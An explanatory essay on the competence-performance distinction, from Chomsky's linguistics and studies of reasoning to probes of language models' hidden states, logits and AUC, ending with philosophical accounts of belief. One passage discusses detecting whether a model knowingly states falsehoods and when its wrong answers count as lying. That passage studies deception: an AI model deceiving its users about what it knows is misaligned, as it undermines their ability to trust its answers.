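# What an AI model knows and what it does: the competence-performance distinction and evidence from hidden states

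## The distinction between competence and performance, and how it reaches language models

Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Linguists drew the distinction for human speakers in the 1960s, and researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small language model that answered YES all 1,200 times it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A classifier that read the numbers inside the model still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones almost perfectly.

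Although both measurements are sound, this model's answers alone would suggest that it cannot tell a valid inference from an invalid one, while the classifier's results alone would suggest that it can.

### Chomsky's definitions

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". His theory described an idealized speaker-listener who lives in a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and uses it without memory limits, distraction, lapses of attention or mistakes. Performance would directly reflect competence only for this idealized speaker. For real speakers, competence is one of several influences on behaviour, so a recording of ordinary talk is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan.

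Slips of the tongue illustrate the difference between competence and performance. *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (Fromkin, 1971) drew on more than six hundred speech errors noted by Fromkin, her colleagues and her friends. One speaker meant to say "tab stops" but said "tap stobs", swapping the b and the p. English speakers pronounce the plural ending as an s sound after p and as a z sound after b, and this speaker used the z sound after the misplaced b. The speaker's knowledge of the plural rule was intact and helped to shape the pronunciation, even though the utterance contained an error.

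Many slips happen when nobody can write them down, so Fromkin did not treat her collection as a random sample, and it cannot settle how often errors conform to the rules. But even a single slip like this one shows that someone who has the relevant knowledge can produce a wrong output. A performance error is a failure caused by something other than a lack of the relevant competence. Linguists usually count a listener's trouble with clauses nested inside clauses as a performance error too, and attribute it to memory.

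In Chomsky's account, a grammar specifies a speaker's competence, meaning what the speaker knows, "not what he may report about his knowledge". People follow rules they have never noticed and may describe them wrongly. By the same reasoning, a language model's statement that it does or does not know something is another output, which is useful as evidence but can be wrong. A grammar also leaves open how people produce sentences. Linguists have to infer the system of rules from performance, much as children do when learning the language.

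### Success without competence, failure despite it

Someone can perform well without competence or perform badly despite having it, a pattern that psychologists call a double dissociation. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but panics and fails. The mark alone is not enough to tell which students have learned the subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same caution to machines, since passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing it does not prove that the capacity is missing.

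The panic is an example of an auxiliary factor, a condition outside the competence under test that can make a competent system fail. The distinction between competence and performance doesn't excuse every failure, because an experimenter can remove the suspected factor and repeat the test. The system may then succeed or still fail.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes one failure that seems to come from a limit on performance and one that seems to come from missing competence. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands could explain that. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which require no handling, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Staring is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, but it suggests that the babies expected the objects to fall,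 which their handling of toys hadn't shown. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not start speaking English, and the shape of their vocal tract might be the whole reason. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't need to speak, the case that chimpanzees lack the competence became much stronger.

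Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which avoids the complaint that the word fits only people. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They also object that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes, and rarely to ask whether a model that fails a task might still have the competence for it. The objection seems fair, but "ideal conditions" needs a careful definition, because with a generous enough ideal, almost any system would count as competent at almost anything.

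### The parts of a language model

The experimenters could change Nim's test and watch what he did. Researchers with access to a language model's program can do the same, and can also record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Each model divides text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these mechanics for non-experts. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer revises each list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from the lists at other positions, and a feed-forward step then processes the list by itself. Both steps add to what is already there, so the update is a sum, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token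 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, and each $\Delta$ is the change one step makes. The list at one layer and one token is called a hidden state.

Gemma 3 4B, the small model that *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examines, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a question of twenty tokens yields 680 hidden states and about 1.7 million numbers. Researchers often search only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. In models of this type, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take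 a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

From the final hidden state at that last position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These output scores are the logits. A standard formula converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The program then chooses a token. It may take the one with the highest score, a rule known as greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

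Choosing a token discards information. Suppose the logits for YES and NO are 3.1 and 1.0 on one question, and 2.2 and 1.0 on another. Greedy decoding gives YES both times, but the logit margin, the difference between the two scores, is 2.1 on the first question and 1.2 on the second. If margins tend to be larger for true statements than for false ones, the logits contain information about truth that the printed answers lack.

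A probe looks for such information further back, in the hidden states. It is a small classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher runs the model on statements whose truth is already known, saves a hidden state for each, and fits a formula to them. A common choice is logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

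The formula multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight from $\mathbf{w}$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that were not used to fit it. Because the probe is fitted to labels that the researcher supplies, it may pick up cues in the wording instead of something the model has computed. Its results therefore need controls.

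### Scoring a probe with AUC

Researchers usually report probe results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is five out of six, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Each tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair, so a system that gives every statement the same score also gets exactly 0.5.

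That last case is the model that always answers YES. Its answers had an AUC of 0.5, while the probe that Villuri and colleagues trained on its hidden states reached 0.96. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion chosen at random, the probe scored the valid one higher about 96 times in 100.

AUC measures only ranking. Adding 10 to all five scores in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83, even though every score is then far above any cut-off between 0 and 1. A score can therefore rank cases well and still lead to the same verdict on all of them. The AUC also depends on which pairs are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that when a probe predicts whether a model's answers are correct, and the comparison mixes answers to different questions, the probe can do well just by recognizing which questions are hard.

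### When outputs and hidden states disagree

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found broader evidence of a similar conflict in eight models, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. They used 80 yes-or-no questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted their probe only on questions where evidence and common sense agree, then applied it unchanged to these 80. In every model, the probe achieved an accuracy of at least 0.969 in recovering the answer that the evidence supported. The models' own Yes and No answers, from the same run, had accuracies between 0.35 and 0.525.

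Ding and Zhang say the models fall back on common sense when they answer. The results only partly fit this description. A model that always gave the commonsense answer to these questions would score close to zero, but accuracy was near one half, so the answers followed the evidence about as often as they went against it. The gap between probe and answer is large whether or not the description is right.

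Ding and Zhang sort the possible outcomes into a grid by whether the hidden state contains the supported answer and whether the output gives it. When the hidden state contains the answer but the output is wrong, the model corresponds to the student who panics. A right output without the answer in the hidden state corresponds to the student who cheats, a case they connect with the existing label "causal parrot".

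Hidden states are better regarded as evidence about competence than as competence itself. They add to the evidence from outputs and come from an earlier point in the computation. Competence is supposed to explain what a system can do across many occasions, but a model produces a hidden state on one occasion, in response to one prompt, and a change of wording can alter it just as it can alter the answer. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) comes close to equating hidden states with competence when it proposes analysis of a model's internal representations as the measure of competence and behavioural tasks as the measure of performance.

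Claims about a model's knowledge, honesty or capability rest on one of two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model outputs, including its answers, actions and reports about itself. Hidden-state evidence comes from its internal computations before the output scores. When the two disagree, there is no reason to expect that the same kind should count for all three claims, because the claims are about different things.

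A claim that a model knows something is a claim about competence, and neither behavioural evidence nor evidence from hidden states automatically outweighs the other. Repeated wrong answers are weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge if the answer format caused them. A successful probe shows that an outside observer can extract the answer from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information. If competence is what explains behaviour, there is little reason to count information that never affects behaviour as competence.

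Honesty depends on whether a model says what it believes, so its answer alone cannot show whether it is honest. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes that a wrong answer may hide knowledge that the model has or result from a lack of knowledge. To show that a model knowingly said something false, an investigator needs separate evidence that the model believed it was false. That evidence might come from hidden states or from the model's answers to the same question in other settings, but it may not be enough. The model that always answered YES was wrong about invalid conclusions even though its hidden states distinguished them from valid ones. Because it also answered YES to the valid ones, its wrong answers are weak evidence that it was lying.

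Repeated failures cannot quite prove that a model is unable to do something, because a prompt that nobody has tried might succeed, and one genuine success would refute the claim. A signal in the hidden states is a reason to suspect that a better prompt would succeed, but recognizing a valid conclusion is a different task from deriving one, so the signal may not carry over. How much the signal matters also depends on the purpose of the claim. A company that wants software to check proofs needs correct verdicts in the output, so a verdict that stays in the hidden states is useless to it. An evaluator who has to rule out a dangerous ability cannot dismiss a hidden signal so easily, because someone else may find a prompt that brings the ability out.

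## When a mistake may be called a performance error

Linguists' standard example of a performance error is people's failure to understand clauses nested inside other clauses. English speakers easily understand "The cheese that the rat stole was stale." Many have to reread "The cheese that the rat that the cat chased stole was stale," and almost no one can follow the sentence with one more clause in the middle. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky's tradition, count all of these sentences as grammatical. They say that people know the rule that produces the sentences but run out of memory while applying it. A sceptic could answer that people have no such rule, and that memory is just an excuse for the theory's wrong prediction.

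### How a rule and a limited memory predict failure

Three rules are enough to produce the cheese sentences:

$$\text{S} \to \text{NP VP} \qquad \text{NP} \to \text{the N} \qquad \text{NP} \to \text{the N that NP V}$$

The arrow means "can consist of". A sentence (S) can consist of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP), and a noun phrase can be as short as "the" and a noun (N). The third rule is recursive, meaning it can apply to part of its own output. It builds a noun phrase that contains another noun phrase and a verb (V). The inner noun phrase can contain another, and the rule sets no maximum depth. To stop the grammar at two levels, a linguist would have to add a rule that counts levels. According to the philosopher Dupre (2022), in *Realism and Observation*, generative linguists widely assume that rules of syntax cannot count.

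Now suppose that a listener hears the words in order and has to remember each noun until its verb arrives.

| Words heard | Nouns still waiting for a verb |
|---|---|
| The cheese | 1 |
| that the rat | 2 |
| that the cat | 3 |
| chased | 2 |
| stole | 1 |
| was stale | 0 |

With $d$ clauses nested one inside another, a listener must hold up to $d + 1$ nouns in memory at once, so a listener with room for $k$ nouns should fail when $d + 1 > k$. For example, someone with room for two nouns should fail at two nested clauses but manage one, while room for three should move the failure to three clauses.

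Rearranging the sentence removes the problem. In "The cat chased the rat that stole the cheese that was stale," each noun gets its verb almost at once, so the count never rises above one. Linguists call this structure right-branching because each new clause attaches on the right. If memory is the obstacle, people should be able to follow much longer sentences of this kind, and the nursery rhyme "This Is the House That Jack Built" shows that they can.

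Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, worked out a general version of the argument. They measured a sentence's degree of self-embedding, or how many times in a row a phrase contains another phrase of the same type with words on both sides of it. Given a grammar and a number $m$, their procedure constructs a device with a fixed memory that can find the structure of any sentence up to degree $m$ and fails only on deeper self-embedding. A larger $m$ requires more memory, but the grammar stays the same. For the class of grammars they considered, no device with a bounded memory could do better.

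The argument doesn't fix the value of $m$, so a linguist could set it to whatever depth people fail at. The prediction about which kinds of sentence fail is harder to adjust. Victor Yngve, another linguist of the period, proposed instead that speakers plan a sentence from the largest phrase down and have to remember every phrase they have postponed. Phrases that branch to the left, such as "my sister's friend's neighbour's dog", should then be hard, because the speaker has to postpone one noun after another. But they are easy, and Miller and Chomsky cited such cases as evidence against his theory. Both theories explain failures by limited memory but predict different failures, so an appeal to memory explains little unless it specifies what speakers have to remember.

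Miller and Chomsky observed that nesting phrases of the same type seems to be harder than an equal amount of nesting with different types. Even the more successful theory, a simple count of waiting nouns, doesn't explain this difference.

### What time and paper should change

Miller and Chomsky compared two imaginary devices to separate missing knowledge from missing memory. One stores the full grammar but has only enough memory to handle some of the sentences. An engineer has designed the other to handle exactly those sentences. The two behave identically, so their successes and failures don't reveal which is which. But with more memory, the first device can handle deeper sentences without new instructions, whereas the engineer would have to redesign the second.

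The contrast between competence and performance has also been drawn for arithmetic. Someone who knows how to multiply cannot multiply large numbers in their head but can do it on paper. Tienson (1983) remarks in *Linguistic Competence* that buying a pencil does not add to anyone's knowledge of arithmetic.

A listener who knows the rule for relative clauses should therefore do better with a written copy and time to study it. Miller and Chomsky took it as known that memory aids help people, and did not run an experiment here. Their claim is plausible because a reader with a pencil can link "cat" to "chased", "rat" to "stole" and "cheese" to "was stale", working outwards from the middle.

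But that reader may be solving a puzzle by a method invented on the spot, in which case the success comes from something newly learned rather than a rule the reader already knew. A fair experiment would supply the paper without hinting at the method, and would check that readers do not become equally good at making sense of word strings that the grammar excludes.

### Later data on nesting

Collections of real speech and writing fit the memory account fairly well. Writers nest clauses in the middle of a sentence up to three deep, while speakers almost never go beyond one level. A limit on memory predicts this difference because readers, unlike listeners, can look back, but writers also favour longer and more elaborate sentences for other reasons.

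Clauses can be nested more deeply at the end of a sentence than in the middle. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports data from English, Finnish, German and Swedish in which people avoid going beyond three levels in simple kinds of text and beyond five in complex ones. Each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth. The memory account predicts the difference between the two positions, but it does not predict the steady decline, since the number of waiting nouns stays at one however many clauses a writer adds. The study attributes the limits to stylistic preference and ultimately to the way people process language. Rarity is also weaker evidence than misunderstanding, because people may avoid sentences they could understand.

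In recall experiments, people make mistakes even on sentences with a single nested clause, and their recall does not drop sharply when a second is added. A memory with a fixed number of slots is therefore too simple a model. Some listeners also seem to hear a doubly nested sentence as a garbled version of a sentence with one nested clause, which suggests that they are not attempting the full structure.

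A comparison between English and German readers poses a bigger problem for the standard account. English readers often find a doubly nested sentence easier when its middle verb is missing, as in "The cheese that the rat that the cat chased was stale," even though this makes it ungrammatical. The usual explanation is that overloaded readers forget that a third verb is due. But the same omission makes German sentences harder for German readers. There is no reason to think that Germans have better memories. German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so its readers get a lot of practice waiting for verbs. If practice with a language changes how much of a sentence its speakers can hold in memory, then memory and knowledge of the language are not as separate as the standard account assumes.

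### Whether a grammar is an idealization

Tienson argues that Chomsky's description of an ideal speaker combines two different kinds of simplification. Treating the community as uniform is a convenience, because the linguist ignores small differences in vocabulary and pronunciation but could, with enough patience, describe each speaker separately. Ignoring limits on memory and attention suggests something more like the ideal gas laws, which state how a gas would behave under conditions no real gas meets. On that reading, a grammar describes the performance of an imaginary speaker, which real speakers match more or less closely.

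Tienson thinks the comparison with gases is a mistake because the ideal gas laws do not describe any component of a real gas. Linguists, however, intend a grammar to describe processes in each speaker that produce knowledge about a sentence when the speaker needs it. Those processes are present even when memory or attention fails. *Pullum on the competence-performance distinction* (2015), a blog post by a generative linguist, makes a related point against the idea that competence is performance with the noise removed. Many sentences that a grammar allows will never occur in anyone's speech, so removing the noise from real speech would not yield them.

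The dispute affects what counts as evidence. If a grammar describes an imaginary speaker, calling a failure a performance error means only that the speaker would have succeeded under better conditions. If it describes a mechanism, the mechanism should leave traces even in the failure, like the correct plural ending in the slip "tap stobs". The claim about a mechanism is stronger and easier to refute, so it is more useful for judging whether a particular failure was a performance error. But a grammar does not specify how the mechanism interacts with memory and attention, so it cannot by itself predict which sentences people will get wrong.

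### What sorting the data commits a linguist to

Dupre argues that linguists cannot do their ordinary work without believing in the mechanism. His main example is the rule that English sentences need a subject. "Am hungry" is bad English, though its Spanish equivalent, "tengo hambre", is fine. Though it was not designed to, the rule also explains why English speakers say "It's raining", with an "it" that refers to nothing, while Spanish speakers can say just "llueve".

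Yet English speakers also say "found it" and "love you". Generative linguists mostly keep the rule anyway and attribute the missing subjects to efficient communication, since speakers tend to drop a subject only when the listener can tell who or what it is.

Linguists could easily write a looser rule that covers "found it", for example by making subjects very probable instead of obligatory. They prefer the simple rule, in part because children have to learn the language from limited and varied experience. According to Dupre, this preference would make no sense if linguists only wanted to predict what people say, because utterances like "found it" are common and regular. Linguists set these utterances aside because they believe that a different psychological system causes the missing subject. Anyone who gives this reason must think that the systems are real, so sorting data into competence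 and performance means accepting that a real inner system lies behind the competence data.

This argument establishes what linguists have to believe, but they might be wrong to believe it. Dupre accepts that a sceptic could reject generative linguistics altogether. The argument does clarify that calling a mistake a performance error means claiming that a system for the task exists and that something else interfered with it, and both claims need support.

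The distinction was attacked as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a 2008 interview with the linguist Adele Goldberg, because theorists who can decide which data are relevant to their theory can escape every counterexample. Dupre replies that performance effects still have to be explained by something outside the theory of competence. If "found it" is a performance effect, somebody should be able to explain it by memory, perception or speakers' intentions, and repeated failure to do so would cast doubt on the classification.

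The reply is reasonable as long as somebody does that work. But Dupre goes further and holds that setting data aside in this way generally does not count against a theory, which seems too lenient. A theory that needs a new outside cause for every sentence that doesn't fit has less support than one that explains many failures by a single limit on memory.

### Objections from linguists who study use

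Many linguists would not sort the data this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) describes a group it calls emergentists, some of whom call themselves usage-based linguists. They explain the structure of languages by general mental abilities and the needs of communication, and they see a language as a largely conventional system of constructions, some fixed and some abstract. If they are right, memory and communicative purpose helped shape grammar, and a linguist who subtracts their effects may be discarding part of the explanation.

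On this view, a speaker who has met many sentences with one nested clause, a few with two and none with four may have learned patterns for the shallow cases and nothing about the deep ones. Failure at four levels would then be an ordinary lack of knowledge. The German readers fit this idea well. Miller and Chomsky assumed that people understand deeper nesting as soon as they have enough memory, without practice or teaching. Clear evidence of that would count against the idea.

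The anthropologist Dell Hymes objected in the early 1970s that Chomsky had defined competence too narrowly. People also know when to speak and what is appropriate to say to whom, and Hymes wanted a theory of "communicative competence" that included this knowledge. He asked whether the grammar permits an utterance and also whether the utterance is feasible for people. By his standard, a sentence with four nested clauses may be grammatical but is not feasible, and rephrasing it shows competence.

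A commenter on *Pullum on the competence-performance distinction*, who works on these questions, complained that the term "performance" conflates several distinctions. One is between a system and what it produces, and another is between knowledge that serves many tasks and the separate systems that apply it in speaking or listening. The commenter added that people mostly use the competence-performance distinction "to close down discussion". Naming the particular factor that interfered avoids much of this trouble, because other researchers can then look for it.

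### Whether errors in reasoning can ever show incompetence

The charge that any failure can be excused has the most force in the study of reasoning, where one philosopher defended a position very close to it. One of the experiments in that debate is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. A participant sees one side of each of four envelopes and has to choose which ones to turn over to find out whether a rule is true, such as "an envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." The right choice is the envelopes showing the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

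In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) reports that five of 128 university students solved an equivalent problem with circles in place of letters and numbers. Some participants saw a card break the rule and still insisted they had not needed to look at it.

Cohen (1981), in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment could show that normal adults have a faulty competence in reasoning. In his view, philosophers establish the rules of good reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest set of principles that fits most of them. Psychologists describing people's competence would have to use the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way, so their theory must match the philosophers' theory. On this account, normal adults have a correct competence by construction, and every mistake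 they make must come from something else, such as inattention or a lapse of memory.

Stich attacks the assumption that there is only one competence to describe. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and people might differ in their principles of reasoning too. If they do, Cohen's method yields several sets of rules and no way to choose among them. If each person's rules were right for that person, any inference that matched the reasoner's habits would be acceptable. Choosing the majority's rules would be no better, because most people may well ignore some principle of statistics that they should follow. Stich proposes to judge reasoning by the considered principles of experts instead. On this view, a person's competence can be faulty, and education can improve it.

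Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, explain why the analogy between reasoning and language fails here. A normal speaker's linguistic competence cannot be wrong, because it makes no sense to ask whether the grammar of French or that of Chinese is the correct one. But we can sensibly ask whether one way of reasoning is better than another.

This reply refutes the claim that experiments could never reveal a faulty competence, but it does not show that the selection task has revealed one. Stich thought it "extremely plausible" that people differ substantially in their competence, but he later wrote with Samuels and Faucher that this is not clear.

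The task gives mixed evidence. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a five-penny stamp, 22 of 24 participants answered correctly. Replacing the abstract material seems to have removed an obstacle. But Samuels and colleagues note that no obvious feature separates the versions people do well on from those they do badly on. Some evolutionary psychologists think people have a specialized ability to reason about social exchange. If they are right, success on the easier versions might come from that ability and not from a general grasp of "if" and "then".

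### Infants, a chimpanzee and children's beliefs

Psychologists can often check whether a mistake is a performance error by changing the task. Firestone describes two cases with opposite results. The infants who drop their toys still stared longer at floating objects, while the chimpanzee Nim failed to learn grammar even in sign language.

Staring may require less knowledge than handling a toy does. An infant could find a floating object odd without being able to use the expectation that unsupported objects fall when deciding whether to let go of something. The new task may therefore reveal a more limited competence than an adult's understanding of falling.

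Nim's vocabulary remained far smaller than that of human children with similar experience, and he failed to learn syntactic rules, including those for putting one phrase inside another. His case is therefore unlike that of a listener who can follow a sentence with one nested clause but not one with three. Even though Nim signed, other factors such as low motivation or poor teaching could still explain his failure, but anyone who proposes one of them needs evidence for it.

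Children's understanding of other people's beliefs is a harder case. In the usual test, which Dupre describes, a doll named Sally puts a toy in a box and leaves, and another doll moves the toy to a basket. The experimenter asks where Sally will look when she returns. Children switch from the wrong answer (the basket) to the right one (the box) between the ages of three and five.

One explanation is that younger children lack the concept of a false belief. Another is that they have the concept but misunderstand the question, or cannot yet remember or attend to enough of the story. In versions of the test without these demands, much younger children seem sensitive to false beliefs, which supports the second explanation.

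*Competence and performance revised* (2025) questions whether these explanations are rivals. Working out what a speaker means by a question is a pragmatic skill, and researchers have often treated a lack of it as only hiding the child's understanding of minds. The paper argues that this skill may also shape that understanding. Children learn about minds by attending to some things and drawing inferences from them, so when their pragmatic inferences change, what they learn may change too.

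The paper distinguishes factors that mask a child's competence during a test from factors that change the competence as the child develops. A simpler question shows what the child understands now, but pragmatic skill may still have affected how the child came to understand it. The paper presents this developmental effect as a possibility and outlines experiments that could tell the two kinds of factor apart.

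### Four tests for calling a failure a performance error

Taken together, these cases suggest that a failure deserves the name when it meets four conditions:

1. There is evidence for the interfering factor apart from the failure itself.
2. Success returns when experimenters remove the factor, without any new teaching.
3. The errors follow the pattern that the factor predicts.
4. The factor is not part of the competence claimed.

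The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Stich quotes, asked for "independently motivated theories" of whatever else influences behaviour, and the demand for separate evidence rests on the same idea. Memory meets this demand in the case of nested sentences, because people's short-term memory is also small for material unrelated to grammar. Cohen's argument does not meet it, because he concludes that reasoning errors come from inattention or something similar without requiring any measurement of attention. Dupre doubts that any procedure could separate competence from performance independently of a theory of competence. He may be right, but a linguist can still measure memory without first deciding which grammar is correct.

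Removing the factor blamed for the mistake is the most direct check, but also the easiest to misread. The new task can be easier in unintended ways, as the postage version of the selection task may be. If participants still fail, the result is less conclusive than if they succeed, because a second obstacle may remain. The same cautions apply to language models, which have auxiliary factors of their own, such as the required answer format.

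When removing the suspected cause of a mistake is impractical, the pattern of errors can show whether it is a performance error. Samuels and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that people would multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards by too little, so both groups would guess too low, and the group that started with small numbers would guess lower still. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

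Few people would conclude that the participants could not multiply, because the time limit is known and the errors are the kind it would cause. In another experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune land on a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The median estimate was 45% after the wheel landed on 65, and 25% after it landed on 10. Samuels and colleagues find this result more disturbing, and it is harder to excuse, because the participants surely knew that the number was irrelevant and there is no obvious outside factor to blame.

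Whether a factor lies outside the competence depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is that a listener knows the rule for relative clauses, limited memory is an outside factor, and failing to follow clauses nested three deep may be a performance error. If the claim is that the listener can follow any grammatical sentence by ear, memory is part of the ability, and the same failure shows that the listener lacks that ability.

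## Deciding what it means to say that a model knows something

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" but answers "Sydney" to "Which city is Australia's capital?" Suppose also that researchers have trained a probe on questions about other countries to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they run the model on the second question followed by each city in turn, the probe scores Canberra above Sydney. The wrong answer looks like a performance error, but it is one only if the model has the relevant competence, here knowing that Canberra is the capital.

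Philosophers usually treat knowledge as true belief that meets some further condition, such as coming from a reliable source. It is true that Canberra is Australia's capital, so the harder question is whether the model believes it. Three accounts of belief lead to different answers, and they differ most on how much the probe's result should count as evidence.

### Dispositions to act and answer

On a dispositional account, believing something means tending to act and react as people who believe it do. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) defends this view with the example of beer in a fridge. People who believe the beer is there go to the fridge when they want one, say yes when a friend asks about it, and are surprised if the shelf is empty. On this view, anyone with these tendencies has the belief, whatever inside the head produces them. The Stanford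 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is going on inside his head.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, which people can match more or less closely. In one of his examples, a person would say that a road runs north-south if asked in one way and east-west if asked in another. He calls such cases "in-between" rather than saying that the person has two contradictory beliefs. He thinks a full description of what the person would say and do leaves no further question about what they believe.

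The model in the Canberra example may be the same kind of case. If it gives the right city in 95 of 100 varied conversations about Australia's capital, it closely matches the pattern, and answering "Sydney" is a minor deviation. If it gives the right city in only 50, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes that Canberra is the capital.

Nobody can try every prompt, and two questions are a tiny sample of the model's dispositions. The probe can help testers estimate the rest. If its signal usually accompanies right answers, they have a reason to expect that the model will answer other phrasings correctly. If they then tried hundreds of phrasings and the model kept answering "Sydney", that expectation would be wrong, and on this account the model would not count as believing the right answer, despite the signal. Hidden-state evidence can therefore correct a conclusion drawn from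 a small sample of behaviour, but it cannot override the model's dispositions as a whole.

However, Schwitzgebel counts some inner events among the dispositions, including drawing a conclusion and feeling surprise. A hidden state that showed the model inferring something further from the fact that Canberra is the capital would then be direct evidence of one disposition among many. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that on Schwitzgebel's version, a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. They doubt that belief requires conscious experience, and other dispositionalists, such as Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Marcus, leave it out of their accounts.

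A standard objection to dispositionalism is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. A dispositionalist can answer that the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed. A dispositionalist can say something similar about a model trained to give wrong answers about a dangerous subject, since it might answer correctly after different training. But different training can also teach a model things it did not know, so the dispositionalist has to say which changes of circumstance reveal a belief and which create one.

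### Representations that do causal work

Representationalists hold that a belief is something stored inside the believer. In Jerry Fodor's version, a person believes that Canberra is the capital if they have an inner representation with that content and it plays the role of a belief. It must be available when they draw conclusions or make plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture.

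If the representation is present but the believer fails to retrieve it, the failure is one of performance. Hidden-state evidence can therefore outweigh a great deal of behaviour on this account, provided that it really reveals a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent some feature of the world:

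1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system is able to use that information.
3. Using it enables the system to behave reliably in ways that concern the feature.
4. The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

The information in the first condition is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

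$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before $Y$ is known, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, so that the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit. If a probe correctly classifies 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, its output leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it provides about 0.53 bits of information about whether a statement is true.

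A successful probe establishes the first condition but not the other three. Yetman uses a map of Toronto to illustrate the difference between carrying information about something and representing it. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A visitor navigating by it uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

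In the Canberra example, researchers could alter the hidden states so that the probe favours Sydney, then ask where the Australian parliament meets. If the model then answers Sydney, the signal influenced its answers, and the original wrong answer was probably a performance error. If nothing changes, the signal may be like the ink. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations amount to beliefs.

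A drawback of the representationalist account is that it can make beliefs very easy to acquire. Schwitzgebel describes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's view that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even while rejecting it as absurd, because the mind has stored the representation and it has begun to influence thought. By that standard, a language model might believe every false statement in its prompt. To avoid this result, a representationalist has to distinguish believing a statement from merely processing it, and that depends on what the rest of the system does with the representation.

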